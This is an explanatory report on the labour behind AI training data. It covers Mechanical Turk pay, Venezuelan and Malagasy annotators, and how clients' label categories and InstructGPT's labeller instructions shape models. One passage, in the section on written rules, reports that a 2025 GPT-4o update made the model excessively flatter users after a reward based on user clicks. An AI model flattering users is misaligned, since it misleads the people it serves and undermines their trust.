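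This method fails if some tasks are unpleasant in ways that the listing doesn't reveal. The other method avoids this problem by using experiments in which researchers set the pay for identical work at random. In one type of experiment, a worker who had already agreed to a task received a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a random price. The economists reviewed 18 earlier studies and kept five. They dropped six of the others because the researchers had posted different prices one after another, so the time of day or the mix of workers might also have changed. The five experiments gave much the same answer as the listings, which makes the low figure more credible.

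The elasticity matters because it determines how far below the value of the work a requester can profitably go. Say a label is worth $1 to the requester, who pays w and keeps the difference. Raising the pay by 1% costs 1% of w on every label the requester would have got anyway. It also brings in e% more labels, where e is the elasticity, and each of those earns the requester 1 − w. The best price for the requester is the one at which the cost and the gain are equal, so w = e × (1 − w). For work of any value this becomes

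pay = value × e / (1 + e)

With e at 5, the requester pays 83 cents for a label worth a dollar. With e at 0.1, the requester pays nine.

The nine cents is calculated, because nobody observed what the labels were worth to requesters. It is what a requester who knew the elasticity and cared only about profit would pay. Many requesters were academics, who may have wanted to pay decently or simply copied the going rate. *Appendix for Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2018) treats the formula as the case of an impatient requester, so being in a hurry is not a reason to pay more than it predicts. A requester who can wait has reason to pay even less, because a task that one worker turns down stays on the site until another takes it.

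Dube and colleagues suggest two reasons why competition among thousands of buyers did not remove this power. Workers may have strongly preferred certain kinds of task, so that an extra cent elsewhere did not draw them away. Or they may have found it too much trouble to work out which task was best. Mechanical Turk's listing showed the reward for each job but not how long it would take, and reading the instructions for ten tasks to find the best one makes little sense if each task takes a minute and pays a few cents. The economists' appendix cites theoretical work showing that if preferences differ enough, adding more employers does not bring pay up to the value of the work.

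Hara's figures fit the second reason rather well. Few workers would have stayed with a job paying $1 an hour if they could have seen that another paid $10. Qualifications and the limited supply of good tasks explain some of the gap, but Hara and colleagues also note that workers struggled to tell in advance which low-priced tasks were quick enough to be worth doing.

The elasticity of 0.1 measures how workers already on the site responded to the pay for one small task. It doesn't measure how many would have left Mechanical Turk if all requesters had cut their rates, and that response could have been larger. The study is strong evidence that each requester could pay little and still find workers, but weaker evidence of how far pay could have fallen across the whole platform.

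### Turkopticon

Requesters could look up a worker's approval rate, but Amazon gave workers no comparable record of requesters. Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, two researchers in California, built one with the workers, a website and browser extension called Turkopticon. Its blog describes the purpose as helping workers to "watch out for each other". Workers reviewed requesters on Turkopticon, which displayed the reviews beside the tasks on Mechanical Turk, so someone about to accept a batch could see whether others had found the requester slow to pay or quick to reject work.

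If the requesters' power came from poor information, Turkopticon was a sensible way to reduce it. By the economists' formula, raising the elasticity from 0.1 to 0.5 lifts the most profitable price for a dollar's worth of work from nine cents to 33. Yet the elasticity was still about 0.1 in the listings the economists collected between 2014 and 2017, when Turkopticon had been running for years. It might have been lower without the reviews, but they clearly hadn't created a competitive market. The workers in Hara's sample had a plugin designed to show them what tasks paid per hour, and half of them still made less than about $2 an hour.

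Reviews could only steer workers away from bad requesters. Good requesters did not always have work to offer, and when they did, recommendations brought more workers to the same tasks. A worker who needed money right away might have to take a badly reviewed batch anyway. A review also could not reverse a rejection or restore a worker's approval rate.

Approval rates also had more force than workers' reviews. If a requester set a minimum approval rate, the site shut out every worker below it from the task. A requester with bad reviews could keep posting and find workers who had never installed the extension. Amazon would have had to build the reviews into the site for them to count as much as the approval rate.

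### The end of the platform

In 2018 Amazon tried to present Mechanical Turk as a labelling tool for SageMaker, its machine-learning service. In 2026, Silva's *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* reported that Amazon was still advertising a workforce of over 500,000 contractors, alongside outside vendors in its cloud marketplace. Amazon stopped taking new Mechanical Turk customers that July and shut the platform down on September 30.

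Amazon gave no specific reason for the shutdown, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), which links the timing to the simple tasks that AI systems can now do. That explanation is likely, because paying someone five cents to label whether a photograph contains a dog made sense only while computers couldn't do it. The pictures that Mechanical Turk's workers sorted for ImageNet helped train computers to do this work.

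Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026) gave requesters a month after the closure, until October 30, to approve or reject finished work, after which the site would approve whatever was left. Workers had until November 30 to check their payment settings, and anyone who missed that date would have to contact customer service.

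## Self-driving cars and recruitment in countries in crisis, 2016 to 2021

Around 2017 carmakers began ordering huge numbers of labelled street scenes for self-driving vehicles, and they wanted someone to guarantee that the labels were right. Amazon's Mechanical Turk had always left that to its customers, and it began to lose some of the most demanding ones long before it closed. New platforms offered the guarantee, and they chose and trained their own workers to meet it. By 2018 most visitors to two of these platforms' websites came from Venezuela, where the economy was collapsing.

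### What the carmakers ordered

Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, studied the change as it happened. He interviewed the chief executives of six labelling companies and five workers, logged in as a worker and studied web traffic. He never found out which carmakers used which platform, because the contracts required secrecy, but many of the photographs for labelling showed streets near the headquarters of carmakers in southern Germany.

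Some orders were for boxes around cars and people. Others were for semantic segmentation, in which annotators assign every pixel a category, such as road, pavement or cyclist. One picture could take an annotator up to two hours. The new platforms promised at least 99% accuracy, which still allows large errors in a large photograph. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about 2 million pixels, and 1% of them would fill a square 144 pixels on each side. A distant pedestrian might cover 1,000 pixels, so if the platform measured accuracy by the pixel, an annotator could miss that person altogether and still score above 99.9%. The platforms therefore also needed annotators who had learned which mistakes matter.

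The orders were large but came in waves. Labelling 10,000 pictures at two hours each takes 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. A thousand trained people could finish in half a week but would then have nothing to do until the next order, so a carmaker had little reason to put them on its payroll.

In mid-2018 Scale AI, a San Francisco company, advertised a price of $6.40 for segmenting a whole picture, or $16 for an urgent one. An annotator who took two hours would have earned $3.20 an hour even if Scale had passed on the full $6.40. Schmidt concluded that the platforms could not pay a Western minimum wage and make a profit. His calculation was for work done entirely by hand, and the platforms were reducing the time with software that segmented the picture first and directed people to the doubtful areas. They also looked for cheaper workers.

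### Platforms that trained their workers

Companies such as Mighty AI, Hive and Scale AI took over selecting workers and checking their work, which Mechanical Turk had left to requesters, so clients no longer dealt with the workers. New workers took training courses and rose through levels to reach better-paid tasks. Software tracked their accuracy, and Mighty AI gave new kinds of task to selected groups so they would learn faster.

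Workers gained something from this. The platform paid them every week, so they no longer had to worry that an unknown requester would reject a batch. The tools worked better, and someone answered their questions. All five workers whom Schmidt interviewed liked Mighty AI's platform, but the company had recommended most of them, so the average worker may have been less happy. But moving to another platform became harder, because a worker's level and much of their skill with the tools counted only on one platform.

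Platforms also decided who saw which tasks, usually without explanation. "Why don't I see any tasks?" was the most common question in the forums that Schmidt read. Workers who saw no tasks couldn't tell whether their accuracy had dropped, there were no orders, or the company was giving the work to a smaller group.

The companies used one name for clients and another for workers. Workers knew Mighty AI as Spare5 and signed up to work for Scale AI through Remotasks. A person could label pictures on Remotasks without learning that Scale AI owned it or which carmaker had taken the pictures.

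### The arrival of the Venezuelans

Because clients had no reason to visit the separate websites for workers, such as Spare5, Schmidt could use the sites' traffic to see where the workers were. About 75% of visits to Spare5 in 2018 came from Venezuela. On Hive's site for workers, Venezuela's share rose from 55% to 75% during the year. Hive's chief executive reported that registrations had grown from 100,000 to 300,000 in the first half of 2018. Schmidt estimated that at least 200,000 Venezuelans were looking for work on the two platforms.

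That number is rough. Traffic data count visits, so someone who checks for tasks ten times a day counts more than someone who checks once a week. The people Schmidt interviewed also switched between the two sites, and some may be counted in both crowds. But even half as many people arriving within about a year would have been remarkable.

Venezuelans found the platforms through friends, forums and YouTube, so the platforms hardly had to look for workers. The three Venezuelans Schmidt interviewed made $1.50 to $2 an hour. They had trained relatives and friends to do the same work, although they knew that more workers would probably mean lower pay. One engineering student said that some colleagues preferred to keep the "goose that lays the golden eggs" a secret.

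Two older women who worked for Spare5, in Brazil and Italy, told Schmidt that after the Venezuelans arrived there were fewer tasks and the price of some dropped from five cents to two. One woman's earnings had fallen from $100 a week to $50. Both had other income and could treat the work as a hobby. The surplus of workers was useful to the platforms because people waiting for tasks cost them nothing and could start as soon as a carmaker sent an urgent order.

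### Why a few dollars were worth having

The most detailed account of these workers' lives is *Deeply Embedded Wages* (2024) by Julian Posada, a sociologist who grew up in neighbouring Colombia. It draws on 38 interviews in Spanish between February and August 2021, with four follow-ups in November 2022. Posada found people through online groups for annotators and then asked them to introduce colleagues. Most of them lived in Venezuela, and they worked for three platforms, which he gave pseudonyms.

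Prices in Venezuela rose by 2,348% in 2021. One worker, Katherine, said a dollar might cost 2,800 bolivars in the morning and 3,000 by one o'clock. Bolivars received that morning would have lost almost 7% of their dollar value by then. Shops adjusted their prices to the street exchange rate, which people looked up on Instagram.

Another worker, Enrique, said that his partner earned seven million bolivars a month when a dollar cost three million, which made her salary worth about $2.33. Scale AI later put its average pay in Venezuela at a little over 90 cents an hour, so three hours of labelling paid more than her monthly salary. But Enrique estimated that his household of four needed about $50 a week for food alone, which would have taken some 55 hours of labelling at that rate.

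Many of the workers had trained for better jobs. Olivia, a petroleum engineering graduate, had tested oil in a laboratory at the state oil company until it laid her off during the pandemic. According to *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), over half of Venezuelan data workers had a degree, and platform work was the main income for three quarters of them. *The digital labour of artificial intelligence in Latin America* (2025) describes this as a kind of virtual brain drain, in which engineers and scientists stay in the country but spend their days on low-paid tasks for clients abroad.

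Public spending had made the work possible. Some annotators used a Canaima, a laptop the government had given to schoolchildren in better years, which families had kept or resold. The state also subsidised internet access, and electricity was free, though power cuts were frequent. Posada points out in *Embedded Reproduction in Platform Data Work* that the platforms paid no taxes in Venezuela, so they benefited from these services without helping to fund them.

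### Families, shared accounts and private groups

None of the people Posada interviewed lived alone. María and Rogelio had four children, two of them adults, and everyone but the youngest worked for one platform on the family's two computers. The parents treated it as a full-time job, and the children took over when the parents were cooking lunch or had sore backs. In other homes a wife, mother or aunt who didn't label data did most of the cooking and cleaning, which left the annotator free to watch for tasks.

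People also shared accounts, sometimes because they had no other way to get access. Andrés used a cousin's electronic wallet because he had no passport. *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (MIT Technology Review, 2022) reports that on Appen, an older platform, tasks for new accounts almost disappeared as more people joined. A newcomer who wanted regular work had to buy someone else's account, and Appen could close it for breaking the rules.

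Workers had to pass tests before they could start on many tasks, and nobody paid them for the training. All three platforms in Posada's research mixed data that the client had already labelled into the tasks, and the software could shut a worker out of a task for giving a different answer from the client's. People who lost their accounts also lost any money still in them.

Private groups on messaging apps provided some of the help that the companies didn't. Members translated instructions from English, wrote guides and ran programs that sounded an alert when a task appeared. Some groups charged $3 to $5 a month and checked each member's home address against the electoral register. Posada recruited most of his study participants through such communities, so well-connected workers were probably overrepresented. But their connections gave them little bargaining power. When users of one platform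 used Facebook to propose a strike, it didn't happen because people depended too heavily on the income.

### Turning the pay into bolivars

The new platforms paid in dollars or in digital money tied to the dollar, a clear improvement on Mechanical Turk's shop credit. But few food sellers accepted these payments, so workers usually had to find a broker who would take the digital money and deposit bolivars in a local bank account. They could lose money at each step.

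| Route | What the worker needed | What Posada found that it cost |
|---|---|---|
| PayPal | An email address, then an identity document or credit card | 0.89% of a transfer in June 2021, rising to over 5% on $100 |
| Airtm, a Mexican service | An identity document and a photograph for facial recognition | 1.25% commission; the balance could only go to another Airtm user |
| A wallet such as Binance | An identity document and often a photograph | Lower fees, but possible losses for anyone who kept cryptocurrency |
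| A local broker | A contact they could trust, often through a private group | The broker's fee, plus any subscription to the group |

Eduardo, who made about $100 a month on a platform that used PayPal, belonged to one of the paid groups. If he had moved the whole $100 at once, PayPal would have taken more than $5 and his group another $3 to $5, close to a tenth of his pay, before he met a broker. He put $50 into cryptocurrency instead of bolivars. It doubled, but he lost much of the gain when prices fell in mid-2021.

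Identity checks could be as serious a problem as fees. Roberto, a Black worker whose platform paid through Airtm, waited a month for the system to verify him while moderators threatened to close unverified accounts. Posada connects the delay to the verification technology, which is known to be inaccurate with darker skin.

### Remotasks opens and closes a programme

Scale AI, in which Meta later bought a large stake, launched Remotasks in 2017 and recruited country by country. It started with the Philippines and Kenya, where wages were low and many people spoke English and had outsourcing experience. In 2019, after a rise in sign-ups from Venezuela, its executives decided to make the country a centre for labelling lidar scans, according to MIT Technology Review. Lidar uses a laser to record a street as a three-dimensional cloud of points, and these scans are among the hardest data to label.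 The company attracted workers with referral codes and social media advertisements that led them to expect good money.

Later that year, Uber bought Mighty AI and restricted access to Spare5. This unintentionally helped Remotasks, because large numbers of Spare5's workers moved there.

In early 2020 Scale AI invited Venezuelans to join Remotasks Plus, which offered a minimum hourly wage, bonuses and extra training, making it closer to a job than anything on Mechanical Turk. *How do platforms pay data workers?*, by Posada, Quijano and Tubaro, uses Remotasks' records of the hours, quality scores and pay of every Venezuelan in the programme. The number of workers grew steadily through 2020, and the programme became the main source of income for many of them, although a small group did most of the work.

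The records also support some of the workers' complaints. Posada and colleagues found unclear rules for awarding bonuses, imposing penalties and adding hours, and a limit on the hours the company would pay for, which MIT Technology Review puts at 60 a week. Scale AI cut the bonuses at the start of 2021 and closed the programme in April, telling members on the chat service Discord that it had been an experiment and was over. Many said they never received their last payment. Matt Park, a senior vice president at Scale AI, replied that the company's records showed no outstanding payments.

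Scale AI had ended an offer to Venezuelans, who could still use the ordinary version of Remotasks. Ending the offer was much easier than closing a data-entry office in Barbados, where an employer had staff and a building to deal with. By 2022 the share of Remotasks logins from Venezuela was falling, and the company was advertising in Kenya and holding training camps in Nairobi.

### Pay in different countries

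Appen's chief technology officer told MIT Technology Review that the company adjusted its price per task to the minimum wage where each worker lived. Scale AI denied doing anything similar, and Park said that it set pay by project. But pay set by project would still vary by country if the company sent different projects to different countries. Scale AI planned to concentrate lidar work in Venezuela, but its pay records for other countries would be needed to show whether its pay varied in this way.

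Annotators in Venezuela and North Africa suspected that the company treated Filipinos better, but Filipino annotators had much the same complaints. The Washington Post interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks workers in the Philippines for an investigation that The African published as *Behind the AI boom, an army of workers in digital sweatshops* (2023). All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or cancelled payments for finished tasks. Workers often earned far less than the legal minimum, which ranged from $6 to $10 a day by region, though they sometimes earned more.

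One of them, 23-year-old Charisse, spent four hours on a task that was supposed to pay $2 and received 30 cents, according to the investigation, which Rosano quotes in *Behind the AI boom, the armies of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'*. Even if Remotasks had paid the full $2, she would have earned only $4 for an eight-hour day, less than the minimum wage.

Scale AI answered that it was always improving the pay system and that "delays or interruptions to payments are exceedingly rare". It said on its website that it was proud to pay a living wage. The company's statement didn't explain the low hourly pay, and "exceedingly rare" is hard to reconcile with 34 out of 36 people having reported payment problems. Former employees put the number of Filipinos on Remotasks at 10,000 or more, and a sample of 36 is too small to establish how many of them had lost money. Reporters may also have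 heard first from those with a grievance.

### From France to Madagascar

Many French technology companies took a different route, buying data work from poorer French-speaking countries as well as within France (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025). The study, *Where does AI come from?*, began with data workers in France and followed the work to Madagascar, a former French colony. There the researchers interviewed 180 workers, along with managers and others, and observed four companies in the capital, Antananarivo.

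These companies had offices and supervisors. Tubaro and colleagues found that such firms gave workers more stability but less flexibility than the platforms did. Specialised platforms such as Spare5 had partly adopted this model by training and supervising their crowd workers.

Language mattered more in Madagascar than in Venezuela. About 26% of people in Madagascar speak French, which workers need to correct software that reads French invoices. Outlining a car requires no French, though it is easier to discuss the rules with a manager who shares the client's language. Venezuelan annotators often worked from English instructions that other workers had translated for them.

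Madagascar also exported computer services and had a free-zone regime that favoured foreign investors, much like the export zones Fröbel had described in the 1970s. These advantages overlap with the colonial connection, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Tubaro and colleagues used Egypt for comparison. Only about 3% of Egyptians speak French, and the country's computer services firms sold less abroad and had more varied links with Europe and Asia. This is consistent with the idea that language and history directed French orders to Madagascar, but the researchers interviewed managers at only three companies in Cairo. Neither a shared language nor a colonial past was essential, since Venezuelan annotators worked mostly for clients in the United States, with which they had neither an official language nor a colonial history in common.

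Clément Le Ludec and Maxime Cornet, who took part in the research, note in *How low-paid workers in Madagascar power French tech's AI ambitions* (The Conversation) that French AI companies relied on the American technology giants for hosting and computing power and on former colonies for data work.

In *The problem with annotation*, Le Ludec, Cornet and Casilli (2023) traced two products for shops, a checkout terminal and a program that detects shoplifters, from the French developers to the people handling the data. They conclude that commercial AI adds another link to a chain of outsourcing rather than removing service jobs through automation. Two products are a narrow basis for a claim about commercial AI in general, but they show that a system sold in France as automatic could depend on staff in Antananarivo.

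## Who decides what a label means, 2019 to 2026

Annotators in Caracas and Antananarivo chose labels from lists that other people had written. If an annotator thought a category was wrong or missing, the list usually stayed the same and the annotator's score went down.

Miceli and Posada (2022), in *The Data-Production Dispositif*, studied how these lists reach the worker. Between 2019 and 2021 they collected 210 instruction documents and held 55 interviews, mostly with data workers. They also did tasks themselves on three platforms operating in Venezuela and observed an outsourcing firm in Buenos Aires. They gave all four companies false names. "Dispositif" is the philosopher Michel Foucault's word for a set of rules, people and objects that together make one way of seeing things seem natural.

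### From the client's list to the worker's score

The client's engineers start with the product they want to sell and work out which labels it needs. An engineer at a German company told Miceli and Posada that "noise is what doesn't fit your guidelines." Written instructions then define each category and give examples, often as if the reader were American. In one document every example of a "mail truck" belonged to the US Postal Service. In another, "foreign language" meant any language except English.

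The labelling software offers the same categories in a menu. On the three platforms, workers could neither add a category nor suggest a change.

The platforms then checked the answers in three ways. The software showed a worker the same item twice and treated inconsistent answers as spam. It compared some answers with existing labels. It also seems to have compared workers with one another and taken the most common answer as correct, although Miceli and Posada inferred this from interviews and earlier research on Mechanical Turk. In the Buenos Aires firm, reviewers and quality analysts checked the answers, and the client sometimes received workers' scores.

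These checks measure whether annotators agree with themselves, with the client and with their colleagues. Platforms call the result accuracy, although none of the checks compares a label with the thing in the picture. This works well if the client's categories are sound, but annotators who notice something the client has overlooked will score lower than those who don't.

### One sentence, two readings

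Gonzalo, a Venezuelan, labelled hateful social media posts on the platform that Miceli and Posada call Workerhub. He told them that the instructions gave simple examples, while the real posts needed interpretation. He said the client would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, but a Latino would read it differently.

Suppose the platform mixes 20 test posts into his work and requires 90% accuracy, and three of the posts resemble this sentence. If Gonzalo labels all three as hateful, he gets 17 out of 20, or 85%, and loses access to the task. If he changes his mind after the first two, he gets 18 and just passes. But the software may then show him one of those two posts again, and his new answer will contradict his old one. His safest course is to guess the client's view from the beginning. The guides that workers wrote for one another helped them guess, and as more people followed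 a guide, a dissenter became more likely to fail the comparison with colleagues as well.

The sentence was Gonzalo's example, and Miceli and Posada don't reproduce the client's answer to it. A social media company might have a reason to allow the sentence, such as letting users argue about immigration. But Miceli and Posada do reproduce one hate speech task that covers discrimination or "negativity" towards a group because of a protected attribute, and Gonzalo's reading fits that wording at least as well as the client's.

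He had no way to put this argument to the client. Another Workerhub annotator, Juan, lost his account and the money in it without explanation. He didn't ask why in the platform's official chat, because he believed people who asked questions there got banned.

### Three projects in Buenos Aires and Sofia

Annotators at outsourcing firms might be expected to have more influence, because they have managers who can answer questions. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied two such firms in 2019 to see whether they did. The one in Buenos Aires hired young people from very poor neighbourhoods, and the one in Sofia hired refugees and migrants from the Middle East. The researchers followed three projects and interviewed 24 people, including managers at other labelling firms and staff at a Berlin company that buys labels.

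In one of the Sofia projects, annotators sorted faces for a Bulgarian company developing facial recognition for phones. The client's email listed seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino and "Afroamerican". None covered people from the Middle East, unless the annotators counted them as Caucasian. The researchers expected the task to cause trouble, but Ali, who managed it, said it was easy and that nobody had asked him about it. To show how he recognised a woman over 65, he zoomed in on the skin around her eyes.

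A prospective client asked a firm in Buenos Aires to count the vehicles in a petrol station video and let the firm choose the categories. The team chose five, then added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks and debated whether ambulances needed their own category. Several people worried about not knowing what the client expected. Nati, the quality analyst, said they tried to guess what the client would value most. Miceli and Posada describe what seems to be the same project and add that the client wanted "neutral" Spanish, so the Argentines also had to work out which of their own words for vehicles would count as neutral.

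Miceli and colleagues conclude that labels reflect the priorities of clients and managers more than the prejudices of annotators, the main concern of earlier research on biased labels. Their evidence is good. Annotators took doubts to reviewers, who passed them to team leaders and then to quality analysts, and the client had the final say. Once, when a client corrected work that a reviewer named Elisabeth had been sure about, she decided she had been wrong.

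The researchers also argue that annotators had come to see the client's arbitrary categories as natural. This is harder to test, because if objections show that clients impose their categories and a lack of objections shows that workers have accepted them, no answer could count against the theory. Some labels, such as "car door", really are obvious. The interviews in Sofia were in English, which many of the annotators didn't speak well enough to explain themselves fully, so they may have had doubts they didn't express.

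The 2020 and 2022 studies share some interviews and evidently cover the same Buenos Aires firm, so the second can't independently confirm what happened inside it. The second study does add the platforms and the instruction documents.

### Secrecy and small tasks

Annotators could learn something about design if they saw how a choice of categories affected the product, but secrecy usually prevents this. In the third project, the Sofia firm outlined damage on photographs of cars for a Spanish client. Only Eva, the founder, had some idea of the purpose, which she believed was an app for insurance claims. Ali briefed the other annotators and checked their work without knowing what it was for. The client asked the researchers not to publish its labels because it considered them a strategic advantage.

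That is a real commercial interest, since a label scheme can show a competitor what a product will do. But workers also have an interest in knowing the purpose. For another client, the Buenos Aires firm asked its workers to photograph their own and their relatives' identity documents and to make altered copies, so that software could learn to spot fakes. Some were uneasy. One manager recalled having to convince them that nobody would misuse the documents, while a confidentiality agreement limited what the manager could reveal.

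Dividing the work into small tasks also limits what people can learn. In the petrol station project, the team leader suggested that each annotator count only one kind of vehicle, which made the work simpler and faster. Someone who counts motorcycles for an hour doesn't have to decide whether an SUV is a car. Babbage noticed the same problem among apprentice watchmakers.

Some people in the Buenos Aires firm did learn more. The client that wanted the identity documents had worked with the firm for four years, paid to train its staff and wrote instructions jointly with its project managers and team leaders. Nati, the quality analyst, had started as an annotator. Platforms have few such intermediate jobs. The platform that Miceli and Posada call Tasksource employed Latin American coaches, but an annotator named Cecilia said the coaches taught people to "think like a machine and not like a human".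 In *Digital Labor*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) reviewed 143 studies of online gig work and likewise report that many workers had little say in how their work was organised or assessed.

### American categories in other countries

Gonzalo's difficulty is common among social media moderators. Pidoux and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, report that moderators in African countries apply guidelines designed for "Anglo-Saxon contexts". Outsourcing firms there mainly moderate posts for English-speaking markets, while the platforms spend little on moderating local languages. A moderator may therefore recognise a dangerous local insult and find no rule against it. If an automatic filter is then trained on the moderator's decisions, it will learn to let the insult through.

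Miceli and Posada found a similar gap in the instructions they collected. Many relied on the groups that American law protects, which leaves out economic class, for example. The two researchers suggest that clients were thinking more about legal risk than about users in other countries.

Distance from the United States doesn't explain every bad rule, though. One client asked workers whether images were racist but told them not to count a cartoon of Jewish figures in an oven, even though antisemitism is familiar to Americans. The client may have wanted a separate label for religious hatred, or it may have made a mistake.

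Local clients have this authority too. Most of the Buenos Aires firm's clients were large local or regional companies, and the one with the petrol station video was local. The facial recognition company in Sofia was Bulgarian, yet it adopted the category "Afroamerican", which makes little sense for most Black people in Europe. So the power to set categories comes partly from paying for the work, and American categories can spread without an American client.

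The 17 firms that Pidoux and colleagues traced across Africa work mainly for North American and European companies. This shows where the orders come from, but not how many models, datasets or benchmarks each region designs. China doesn't fit a simple division between a North that designs systems and a South that labels data, because it has both large AI developers and cities that specialise in annotation.

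### The people who labelled for InstructGPT

One of the best-documented cases for chatbots is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI trained to follow instructions and described in 2022, months before it launched ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance platform Upwork. The contractors wrote example answers and ranked the models' own answers.

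OpenAI chose its labellers partly for how often they agreed with its own researchers. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, and OpenAI compared their judgements with the researchers', using a rough cut-off of 75% agreement. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate questions and said which cultural groups' sensitivities they felt able to recognise.

Only 19 of the labellers answered a demographic survey, and the nationality percentages fit 18 replies: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. The 21 labellers who answered a similar survey for an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), were more likely to be White and American. Both surveys were voluntary and very small, so they are only weak evidence of a change in where OpenAI found its labellers.

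OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned the researchers' preferences as well as the labellers'. The instructions did allow for readers outside the United States, telling labellers that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" wasn't necessarily the American one.

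The instructions could also change which answer counted as better. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. A labeller whose personal values had not changed might therefore choose a useful but risky answer under the first instruction and a safe but less useful one under the second.

Instructions to labellers could also affect the finished model. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict the result accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers suspected that the model tended to hedge partly because they had told labellers to reward answers that expressed uncertainty.

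The labellers' own preferences seem to have mattered less, at least within this pool. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the group left out 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that replacing some labellers with others from the same pool would have made little difference. It doesn't show that people recruited in another way, or given other instructions, would have made the same choices.

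### Written rules and AI feedback

Since May 2024, OpenAI has published the Model Spec, a general document about how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". Outsiders can now read and criticise rules that might once have appeared only in instructions to labellers. But OpenAI still writes the rules, and the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals.

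Written rules don't always prevail over other training signals. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, describes an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model flatter users excessively. The Model Spec already discouraged flattery. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that this had contributed to the problem. Millions of users were in effect annotating responses without instructions, and their clicks worked against the written rule.

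Companies can also use AI feedback. The company writes principles, a model picks whichever of two answers fits them better, and its choices replace some of the human ones used to train the chatbot. Anthropic described an early version, constitutional AI, in 2022. The method is cheap and can apply the same principles to any number of answers, but a model doing Gonzalo's job has no experience of living in Caracas that could lead it to object to a rule. Its earlier training, which may include human preferences, also affects how it interprets the principles. AI feedback therefore probably gives more influence to those who write the principles and less to ordinary annotators, although experts who write marking criteria keep some.

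### Consistency and disagreement

Clients have a good reason to want uniform rules. If half the annotators label a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and the other half don't, the model receives contradictory examples, and engineers can't tell whether its mistakes come from the model or the labels. Eva, in Sofia, said most labelling problems came from people understanding the requirements differently, and seldom from laziness. Annotators often wanted clear rules too, because they found the work harder without them. Miceli and colleagues say standardisation isn't harmful in itself but can be dangerous when only profit guides it.

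Uniform rules can still be wrong. One set of instructions for street scenes told workers to label anyone sitting on the ground or a bench as a pedestrian. The client had apparently forgotten that some people sleep in the street, and later added a separate label for people lying down. Consistent labels under the first rule would have hidden the omission. Someone only had to notice it and tell the client, and an annotator was well placed to do so. A client can require everyone to follow the current rule and still ask workers to report what it leaves out. The Clickrating platform had room for comments on some tasks.

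For some questions, no rule will produce agreement. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, and OpenAI's researchers had agreed with one another about 73% of the time on the earlier summarising project. If every comparison were equally contested, 73% agreement would mean that about 84 people in 100 preferred one answer and 16 the other, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Nobody knows how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from real differences of opinion, because only one person labelled most of the comparisons.

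The usual remedy is to ask several people and take a majority vote, which works for careless mistakes but less well when only a minority understands what a post means. Suppose one in five annotators recognises a phrase as an insult. If three annotators vote on each post, the majority will label it an insult about 10% of the time. If the client pays for five annotators, that falls to about 6%.

Choosing annotators for their agreement can exclude dissenting views before any vote. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes keeping only labellers who agree closely with experts. This removes careless workers, but also anyone who has a good reason to disagree with the experts.

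### Annotators who changed the label scheme

Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, cite earlier research in which disagreement among annotators often pointed to something missing from the categories, especially on social and cultural questions. They tried letting annotators change the categories. Between December 2024 and October 2025, 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries took part in workshops and online labelling of news reports about feminicide, the killing of women because of their gender. The organisers recruited many of the participants from a network they already worked with.

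The organisers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices in English, translated it into Spanish and Portuguese, and presented it to 50 people at the first workshop as a starting point. Small groups labelled articles and discussed the list. At the participants' suggestion, the organisers extended the task to photographs and added a label for passive wording that excuses the killer. Participants also found problems that the organisers had missed, including six in an article that a facilitator had already labelled as a demonstration.

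The first workshop also showed how hard it was to write one list for everyone. The English example "passionate outburst" became *crimen pasional* in Spanish, a phrase long used to excuse men who kill women. Participants from different countries disagreed about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The organisers therefore held separate workshops in Spanish and English in 2025.

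Most people in the Spanish workshop came from Latin America, and they agreed on a working list. One group explained that in Caribbean countries a mention of "machete blows" can mark the people involved as poor, so they widened the category for language that treats people as outsiders. The English workshop had only 14 participants, from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, and they found it much harder to turn local knowledge into shared rules. Gao and colleagues call the aim "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement good enough for a particular purpose and place.

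The organisers paid nothing for the first workshop, then $60 for each later one, or $100 for leading a group. Afterwards 28 people labelled an average of 15.5 articles each, or about 430 counting repeated articles separately. Each person received $40, and those who did more received another $50 to $150. Someone who labelled one article therefore earned $40 for it, while someone who labelled 60 could earn at most $190, or just over $3 an article. The organisers had wanted to avoid rewarding only output. Most feedback on the payments was positive, but some people waited for their money because the universities struggled to pay people abroad.

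The project shows that annotators can improve a label scheme when they know the subject and the purpose. The team had not yet established whether the resulting labels produce a better model. The participants also shared feminist commitments, which made agreement easier than it would be among a random group of social media users. The work took months, whereas a platform might finish it in a week.

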